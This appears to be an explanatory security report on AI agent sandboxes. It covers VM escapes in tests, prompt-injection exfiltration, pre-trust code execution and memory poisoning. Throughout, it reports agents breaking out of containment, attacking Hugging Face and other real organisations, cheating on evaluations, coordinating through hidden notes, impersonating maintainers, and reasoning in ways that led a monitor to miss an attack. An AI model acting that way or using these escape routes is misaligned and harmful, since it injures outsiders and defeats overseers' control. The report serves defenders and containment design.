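Edera also gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside a zone, technical documents about the product and answers to its questions, and told it to break out. The model tried for days without success. This was a harder test than replaying known attacks, since the model could look for new flaws. But Edera designed and ran this test of its own product, and stronger models have appeared since. Edera says such a boundary holds only until somebody finds an unknown flaw in the hypervisor.

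An independent test had the opposite result. Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary VM on Dinaburg's own Linux computer three times.

How much this result matters depends on the test conditions. The model's only task was to escape, and it was set after an incident in which OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The model was a preview version of a system made for security work. It worked for about 12 hours, looked up code and research papers, and gave parts of the job to other agents. An agent that is fixing a bug has no reason to spend half a day trying to escape unless an attacker has redirected it.

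The agent also started outside the VM, with a login to the inside. Dinaburg chose this setup because failed attacks were likely to crash the VM, and accepted that the agent might cheat. The setup probably helped the agent even without cheating, since it could study the host's software and keep its notes after a crash. An agent confined to the VM would have had to work out some details of that software from inside, and a crash could have ended its work.

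Dinaburg counted the first attempt as an escape even though it only froze the host, and was confident that the agent would have succeeded with more work. Dinaburg restarted the host whenever it froze. In ordinary use, the owner would at least know from a freeze that something was wrong.

Even with these allowances, the finding disproves the old assumption that no AI agent can escape an ordinary VM. Companies that run agents on hostile material or test models on hacking tasks now have to plan for such an escape. The immediate danger has changed less for a developer whose agent edits a web page, because nobody has shown an agent escaping a VM by accident during ordinary work.

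VMs also differ in how much they expose to the agent. Dinaburg's ran on QEMU, and Trail of Bits also tried the much smaller Firecracker. According to Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, the agent could not escape from Firecracker but did freeze the host, because Firecracker still relies on part of the host's kernel. Edera argues its own design exposes even less. It has an interest in saying so, and it discloses that Trail of Bits has audited its product and reported no high-priority problems. One failed attempt on Firecracker is weak evidence that a better-funded one would also fail.

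### Whether patches arrive in time

Dinaburg's test is as relevant to patching as it is to VMs. The first attack used a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier and that an available update would have fixed. Nobody had published a working attack for the flaw, so the agent wrote one and was ready to try it after about an hour. People who delay updates often count on attackers needing some time to turn a published flaw into an attack, but attackers may now need very little.

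Dinaburg then installed every available update for Debian 12, an older but still supported version of Linux. The agent escaped again, this time using two flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. The fixes had not reached Debian 12, and the developers had not labelled one of them as a security fix. A user who installs every update can still be running software with publicly visible flaws.

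For the last attempt, Dinaburg rebuilt the VM software from its newest source code with as few features as possible, so the agent had to find flaws that nobody had reported. It found three and combined them with another flaw in the computer's kernel, which lacked the available fix. Patching made the attack harder, because the agent had to do original research instead of relying on published information, but it did not make the attack impossible for a model of this kind.

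Claude Cowork had a similar gap. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Accomplish AI had got the agent out of its VM on a Mac and into the user's system. They used a Linux flaw that kernel developers had fixed in mid-June. Anthropic has reportedly moved Cowork to its own servers by default, but people who ran it on their own computers were still exposed.

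Because the host was a Mac, the Linux flaw must have been in the VM's own kernel. This suggests that some of Cowork's protection depended on that kernel and was lost once the agent controlled it. Anthropic had written in May that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms around the VM would still work if an agent gained full control inside it. A VM can therefore leak even when its hypervisor works, if some of its restrictions are enforced inside the VM.

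AI can also help defenders, as it did when Tencent found the nine-year-old kernel flaw. But whoever finds a flaw, users remain exposed until a fix is written, distributed and installed. NCSC NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand government advice on the growing number of flaws that AI finds, calls effective security controls the best defence. For an agent, these would include a second barrier behind the first and limited access to anything valuable.

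### Standard parts and added parts

The tests above mainly target the isolation layer between the agent and the host. In products, the components companies add around that layer may fail more often, as Anthropic found with its own proxy.

Vercel Sandbox, which runs code in Firecracker VMs, had a comparable problem. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in the sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations without breaking out of the VM.

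Anthropic's judgement that its standard parts were dependable is limited evidence, because it describes one company's experience up to May, before both the Cowork escape and Dinaburg's test. A part can also look dependable because few capable attackers have tried to break it. But the judgement matches the tests in one respect, since the models that got out of containers mostly used mistakes in how they were set up, and a filter a company has just written is likely to contain mistakes too.

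A VM and a network filter protect against different dangers, so replacing a container with a VM doesn't fix flaws in the filter. Red Hat (2026) reports that its VM-based containers isolate an attack on the kernel but don't filter network traffic. The filtering tool it tested can stop data from leaving but can't stop a kernel attack, so Red Hat recommends running both.

### What the UK's cyber agency advises

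Before these tests, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already advised that a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary by itself, according to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance from 2022 and 2024. The NCSC recommends isolation by a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the VM to remove network access and other privileges that the program does not need. Microsoft likewise regards Windows containers as a security boundary only if they are isolated by a hypervisor, according to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022).

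The NCSC did not write that guidance for coding agents on laptops. If it applied there, the local sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex would not meet its minimum, because both share the host's kernel. Cowork's VM would meet it, as would the VMs that Anthropic uses for Claude Code's cloud sessions.

In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice specifically on AI agents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants agents always to run in a sandbox. The advice sets out a scale of isolation, from an agent that runs alongside other programs with no separation to one that has its own computer. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected system with all tools and information downloaded in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency wants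 the agent, its supporting systems and the model kept separate from one another where possible.

The NCSC also warns that agents may find mistakes in a sandbox's configuration or flaws in its software, and advises organisations to use several layers and check the configuration regularly. The test results support this advice. If an agent escapes a misconfigured container inside a VM, it still has to escape the VM, and monitoring software has a chance to detect the first escape before the agent attempts the second.

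### What stronger isolation costs

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to using a VM, because Firecracker's start-up time is negligible in a task that takes an agent several minutes. But each VM needs memory for its own kernel and programs, so a cloud company can fit fewer VMs than containers on a machine. MITRE, a US non-profit that advises on security, therefore presents the choice between containers and VMs as a trade-off between performance and risk.

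More ambitious designs have a higher performance overhead. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) puts the agent in one VM and the program that enforces its limits in another, and uses the processor's hardware to keep them apart. An agent that takes over its own VM, including the kernel, still cannot change the rules or erase the log. On a development board, file operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks, which rarely move large amounts of data.

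However, Airlock is a prototype. It needs modified firmware and a security feature found in recent Arm processors. A version for Intel or AMD machines would require help from those companies. Most users could not install it today even if they accepted the slowdown.

For people who run agents on their own computers, convenience probably matters more than speed. A VM is more convenient than a tight process sandbox in that the agent can install and run almost anything inside it without asking. But, as with a container, someone has to copy or share what the agent needs. Some software also stops working. Edera, for example, won't start a container that requests direct access to the host's network, because that would break the isolation. Anthropic found that connectors were harder to audit inside Cowork's VM and could stop working when the VM was updated.

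Users can avoid much of this work by sharing more with the VM. If they share their whole home folder, the agent can use their real files and settings again, but it can also read or delete them without escaping the VM.

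## Have sandboxed agents reached systems outside?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI all disclosed that agents had acted on real systems outside their tests. In most cases the agents broke into organisations that had no part in the testing. OpenAI's agents had to get through a barrier first. The others already had internet access, either because of a mistake in the test setup or because the testers intended it.

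### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran them without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

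The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and were using its connection to reach the open internet by 8 July.

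On 9 July two agents also broke out of their containers, each separately gaining full control of the VM around it. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network rules blocked it. But the rules allowed traffic to Artifactory, whose security failed, and the agent reached the internet through that service instead.

The agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. They got in by using login details that users had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four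 private code repositories. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used somebody's account at a storage company.

Attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the hidden code by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found the code, and they were trying to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not include it.

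The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in Artifactory, sharing passwords and methods. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents from separate sandboxes that were involved between 7 and 13 July. Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and declined to join in. Their refusal did not protect Hugging Face, because the willing agents could build on one another's discoveries.

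OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. A team there saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed, and responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service, closed the route they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet by a different route.

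OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now runs high-risk code in VMs, with network limits around each sandbox and independent limits around the whole cluster. It has also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. Staff are supposed to pause the work after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

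### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. It appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

An outside partner had built all four exercises. Each told Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and stated that it had no internet access. In fact, a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes what the models did with it:

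- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
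- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided this description was too generous. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

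The instructions may even have made things worse, because a model that has been told it has no internet access can easily assume that any real website it reaches is part of the exercise. Only an actual network block would have kept the models in, and Anthropic believes one would have prevented all four incidents.

Meta and Google had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, gave a Meta model internet access through a misconfiguration, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and not a "sandbox escape". The model had no barrier to break through, but it still reached a network that was supposed to be closed to it.

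Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Here too, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on how to run the tests or which safeguards they needed.

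### A test that was online on purpose

AISI's case differs because the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models, in 122 runs, to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. The developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker.

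In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several attempts failed only because a person was careful.

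| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one agent's single line of activity, which left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and don't show that Mythos 5 takes such actions in one run out of five. The runs at OpenAI were not independent either. An escape rate calculated from separate test runs can be far too low if one agent's discovery remains available to the next. The 44 runs without such actions, spread over five models, are also too few to show that those models are safe.

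In some runs, a mistake in the task's instructions contributed by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI, as AISI had designed it to do.

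### What failed in each case

| Case | Outside access the testers intended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Software packages only | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service |
| Anthropic, four incidents | None | A misconfiguration left the internet open |
| Meta | None | The same misconfiguration |
| Google, May 2026 | None | The same misconfiguration |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet | Agents used it against outsiders |

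Only the OpenAI case shows agents defeating a working boundary. It is also the hardest case to prevent, because OpenAI could not have patched flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI could have given the agents fewer services to attack or added another barrier behind Artifactory, and it has now done both.

At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the boundary was planned but not put in place. This problem affected more companies and was much easier to avoid. Someone could have checked for it by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment before starting the model, much as Anthropic advises Claude Code users to do.

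AISI gave its agents internet access for one purpose, and they used it for others. Something similar had happened at OpenAI in May, before the break-in. The agents didn't have to exploit a flaw to send their first messages to one another, because OpenAI had given them all the same login to Artifactory and they saved notes there. Other agents had permission to browse the web through a controlled service, and they used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's login details. Patching does not help when a service works as its makers intended. The service has to be restricted, for example by letting agents download files but not send anything.

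The July break-in combined these problems, because Artifactory was both a permitted service and a flawed one. A sandbox's network boundary includes every service the agent can reach. Each of those services may have wider access than the agent does, so a company that checks only the container or VM can miss the easiest way out.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right for cases like OpenAI's, where agents returned by a new route soon after the company closed an old one. It is less convincing for the misconfigured tests, where one correct setting would probably have been enough.

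### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had replaced the affected passwords and access tokens and informed the police. The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

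AISI's security team responded faster. The activity began on 25 July, and the team noticed strange outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

The misconfigured tests took much longer to discover. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular says it notified the companies concerned in late July.

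OpenAI has continued to find older cases. In September it disclosed six more incidents, and *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes them as unreleased models hiding errors, misusing login details and moving files online during training and evaluation. In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these as critical but did not discover or disclose them for months. If companies with large security teams take this long, an ordinary business can't assume it would notice an escape.

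Outsiders depend on the companies to report their own findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one that carried out most of the July breach.

### Whether this matters for ordinary use

The main incidents happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve, and they had far more time than most users would give them. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Someone who asks an agent to repair a web page could reasonably say that these incidents have little to do with them.

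OpenAI has evidence for that view. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, first in the research setup and then with the standard instructions and surrounding software of its products. In preliminary experiments, the product setup cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also gave records of the incident to the model that reviews risky actions in Codex, and that model flagged most of the dangerous actions. The filters on OpenAI's public products would also have flagged the hacking tasks themselves.

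Anthropic similarly thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

These results suggest that agents in ordinary products try to break out much less often, but that doesn't make the sandbox stronger. The flaws in Artifactory existed regardless of the model's instructions. OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain a model that was trying to hack things, but the sandbox failed to contain it. AISI writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Prompt injection can also make an agent try to break out during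 a task that gives it no reason to.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave too many attempts. OpenAI does not give the rate before the reduction, but if it were one run in ten, a company with a million runs a year would see about 1,000 attempts a year after it. Safeguards can also fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

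OpenAI's report traces the trouble back to ordinary work during training, so the hacking tasks don't explain everything either. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, so it tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory. Four days later another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking other agents for it. A third agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site. The page had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of its environment and changed the time that way.

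These cases show that a small obstacle in a harmless task can lead an agent to look for a way out of its sandbox. Such obstacles, like dead links and missing files, are common in everyday work. But these agents were still in training and ran without the safeguards of a finished product, so their behaviour doesn't show how often Codex would do the same.

Developers who use agents must choose, as OpenAI did with Artifactory, whether to keep a package service open while the agent works. If they do, they rely on that service to have no serious flaws. By default, Codex cloud cuts off the network before the agent starts, which would probably have closed the route that the agents took in July.

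## What can go wrong while the sandbox works as designed?

An agent can do harm without breaking any of its sandbox's rules. It can send data to an address that the rules allow, or write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. A downloaded project can run commands before the user agrees to trust it, and planted instructions can remain in a saved file until the next session. A stronger container or VM around the agent's commands does little to prevent this.

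### Data can leave through an approved address

When Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview in January 2026, code in its VM could reach only a short list of internet addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an attacker could steal files through that address.

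The researchers gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents. They then played a user who uploads a document from the internet and asks Cowork to apply it to the folder. The document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and, without asking for approval, uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to that account. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in another test the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports that anybody stole real files this way.

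The network filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list. Anthropic later wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

An address on an allowlist identifies a service, and a service usually does many things for many customers. Anthropic's service answers requests to its models, which Cowork needs, but it also stores files. The key sent with each request determines whose account the files belong to. The filter did not check the key, so it allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now treats each approved address as a grant of every function that anyone can reach through it.

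To close the gap, Anthropic put a proxy in the VM that reads requests to its service and passes only those carrying the token issued to that VM for that session. The proxy rejects requests that use anyone else's key and blocks those that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. But an agent that took over the whole VM might be able to interfere with the proxy.

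The security researcher Johann Rehberger had proposed much the same repair before Cowork existed. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described the gap in claude.ai, where the default network setting was labeled "Package managers only". The setting also allowed connections to Anthropic's service, so even a careful user who read the label would not have expected an upload route.

The repair is harder to apply to other people's services. Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the service, so it knows which token is the right one. A company that allows github.com would have to work out which accounts and projects its agents legitimately use, and its proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to check. Vercel's firewall can decrypt and check traffic to chosen addresses. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the firewall can add the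 user's key only to requests for a particular operation, and replace any key that the code supplied. Somebody has to write such a rule for each service, but it might let code in the sandbox submit results to a service without being able to read what is stored there.

In the Vercel flaw that AIR reported in October 2026, by contrast, the sandbox contacted only an approved server, but that server inadvertently passed the data on to one that the filter was supposed to block. Smalley reports that Vercel did not yet know how it would fix this, and that AIR had found no sign of anyone exploiting it.

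Keeping keys outside the sandbox also gives developers a new way to make mistakes. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating coding agents, adds the developer's real key to outgoing requests, but only for destinations the developer has approved. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw that let an approved add-on send that key to an attacker. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the software did not check the destinations again on later runs, so a malicious update could change them. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November. Anthropic similarly warns that remote connectors can change at any time after the user has approved them.

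### Programs outside trust what the agent wrote

A coding agent must be able to change the project folder, which other programs on the computer also read. In July 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presented seven findings by the security company Pillar Security that affected the coding agents Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote something it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then ran it or followed the settings in it.

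Development tools routinely act on the contents of project files. A code editor reads them to find out which version of Python to use, how to build the program and which tasks to start, and it may run what it finds. This was tolerable when people wrote those files and their colleagues reviewed them. An agent can now write them too, perhaps on a stranger's instructions, and the editor treats them the same way.

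| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (three findings) | Tools outside the sandbox ran project files or obeyed settings in them | Fixed |
| Codex | The agent could run a command approved by name in a way that was not harmless | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |
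| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but rated less severe |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's own rules left some system features open | Accepted as valid, but rated less severe |

The last of these is an ordinary hole in a sandbox. Antigravity's rules allowed anything they didn't explicitly forbid, and the list of prohibitions was incomplete. In the Docker finding, as with Artifactory at OpenAI, the agent could reach a service that had wider access than the agent itself had.

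Google patched neither of the Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It reasoned that they were difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious project. Google is right that this makes an attack less likely, but developers open other people's projects every day, and many now use an agent to find out what a project does. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handover, so it has an interest in making the danger look serious. Still, OpenAI and Cursor changed their products in response to its reports.

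Each of those fixes closes one route, and an editor with dozens of extensions has many more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend running such helper programs under the same limits as the agent wherever possible. They also want products to ask the user before an agent changes a file that can start other programs, and to record which files the agent wrote. But an agent often has a good reason to change these files. For example, adding automatic tests to a project may require editing the settings that control what other tools run.

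Claude Cowork lets users share a folder for reading only, or for reading and writing but not deleting. A read-only folder removes the problem for an agent that only answers questions about documents. For programming, a developer could keep the editor and its extensions in the same VM as the agent, so that whatever the agent writes also runs there. This protects the developer's computer until the finished program leaves the VM, when somebody has to decide whether to trust it.

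### Project files take effect before the user agrees

Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a folder before they start work in it. Three of the Claude Code flaws that outsiders had reported to Anthropic by January 2026 let a project run code before the user answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings as it started up.

In this kind of attack, the runtime starts the harmful command itself, without involving the model. A sandbox around the agent's commands therefore doesn't help. Training the model to behave well doesn't help either, because the attack works without the model reading planted instructions or making a bad decision.

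The security company Check Point found several of these flaws. In February, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reported that a malicious project could run commands on the developer's computer and obtain the developer's Anthropic key. Check Point said a thief with the key could also run up charges and read, change or delete files that colleagues shared through the same Anthropic workspace.

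Anthropic had fixed all the reported flaws by then. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it acts on a project's settings, starts external tools or contacts Anthropic's service. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists one flaw of this kind with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. According to NVD, Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix, so most users probably didn't need to do anything.

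The repair is simple in principle, but coding agents have repeatedly needed it. In August 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a similar flaw in Cursor. In September, the company Manifold Security published eight more in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Four of the flaws were still unpatched at the time, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

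These eight flaws came from Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to a project. Heaton explains in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (2026) that the agents run Git when they start, and that settings stored in the project can make Git run a command. That command runs outside the sandbox and without a request for approval. In Claude Code and one other agent, it ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code, before the user had logged in.

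Developers already knew about this danger; paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that VS Code had dealt with it in 2021. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code after a report in April 2026, but the flaw returned in June, and a second route was still open on 1 September. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so other people had found the same flaws independently, and attackers presumably could have too.

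Even if every agent waited for the user's answer, that answer might give little protection. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the trust prompts in all four tools default to "trust". Gemini CLI names the helper programs that a project would start, but Copilot's command-line agent doesn't mention them. Claude Code shows no prompt when it runs on a server that tests software automatically. A user who wants the agent's help to judge an unfamiliar project has to approve it before knowing what it contains.

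Running the entire agent in a throwaway VM would help more. Commands in the project's settings could still run too early, but they would run in the VM, away from the developer's own files and passwords.

### Planted instructions return in the next session

PromptArmor's document caused damage during the session in which the user uploaded it. An attacker can gain more by getting the agent to save the planted instructions, because the agent will then read them every time it starts. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning. The instructions could be saved in the product's memory of earlier conversations, in a shared folder, in the notes that a scheduled agent keeps between runs, or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code.

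Repetition makes a weak attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction in 1% of sessions. If the agent loads the instruction once every working day for a year, or 250 times, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the sessions are independent. The instruction may work months after the user deletes the document it came from.

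There is less evidence for this danger than for the other three. Anthropic lists it among the risks it expects to grow but describes no actual case. The clearest example of material passing between sessions comes from AISI's test, in which one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub and later agents used them. No attacker was involved. Separating the runs did not prevent the transfer because the material was stored outside them.

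A test from November 2026 suggests that agents often follow instructions in a saved file without checking where it came from. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, by rulestack, describes how the company Forever Security found that a web page could put a file of agent instructions into the user's Downloads folder without a click. Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half. The test was not a full case of memory poisoning, in which the agent itself would have saved the instructions during an earlier session.

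Memory also gives an attacker more to steal. In Rehberger's demonstration against claude.ai, the attack stole the user's most recent conversation, which Claude could look up with its memory feature.

Starting each task in a fresh VM removes anything the agent saved there, but not what it saved in a shared folder or the product's memory, which are meant to outlast the session. Anthropic expects more products to use classifiers, small models that screen what an agent loads when it starts, though these will miss some attacks. A product can also stop the agent from changing its own standing instructions, as Codex does with its settings folder. That works for instructions the user writes, but the agent needs to be able to update its memory. For memory, it may be more practical to record each entry's time and source so that a person can find and delete the bad ones.

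Anthropic sees a related problem in systems where one agent reads untrusted material and reports to another. This setup can protect the second agent, which receives a few facts instead of the original text. But if the second agent trusts the report more because another agent in the same system wrote it, planted instructions that make it into the report become more dangerous.

### What isolation hides from the security team

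The monitoring software on employees' computers detects Claude Cowork's VM as a single hypervisor process, so it can't distinguish an agent inside summarising a contract from one collecting every password it can find.

Other records may not fill the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports, even for enterprise customers. Anthropic may have changed this since, and administrators can now retrieve event logs by another route. But a bank or hospital that must show an auditor what happened to a client's file needs to know beforehand that it will have a complete record.

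Companies therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better monitoring. A process sandbox such as Claude Code's runs commands directly on the host's system, where monitoring software can usually record them, but it isolates the agent less than a VM does. A VM hides more of the agent's activity from that software. Installing monitoring software inside the VM would make some of this activity visible again, but an agent that took control of the VM might be able to switch the software off.

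Another option is to monitor the network from outside, which is how AISI discovered its agents' activity. This works best when the traffic looks unusual. The upload from Cowork went to Anthropic's service, which every copy of Cowork contacts constantly, so a network monitor would have been unlikely to flag it.

Even a complete log may contain nothing that looks wrong. Anthropic points out that when planted text in a tool's reply leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool replies before the model reads them, although this takes time and doesn't catch everything. SC Media reports that in the Docker Sandboxes case, the logs did not show that the software had added the developer's key to a request. Pillar's cases are even harder to detect because the agent writes a file, the editor runs it moments later, and nothing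 crosses the network. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need to know both who wrote the file and which program ran it.

### Whether these are flaws of the sandbox

Most of these failures are in what companies build around the sandbox. The barrier around the agent's commands held in the Cowork upload and in most of Pillar's cases, and the commands that ran before the trust prompt did not have to cross it. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes Pillar's findings as a problem of trust rather than classic escapes. Pillar is more critical, and argues that an agent that can write what other systems will later read "was never sandboxed in the first place".

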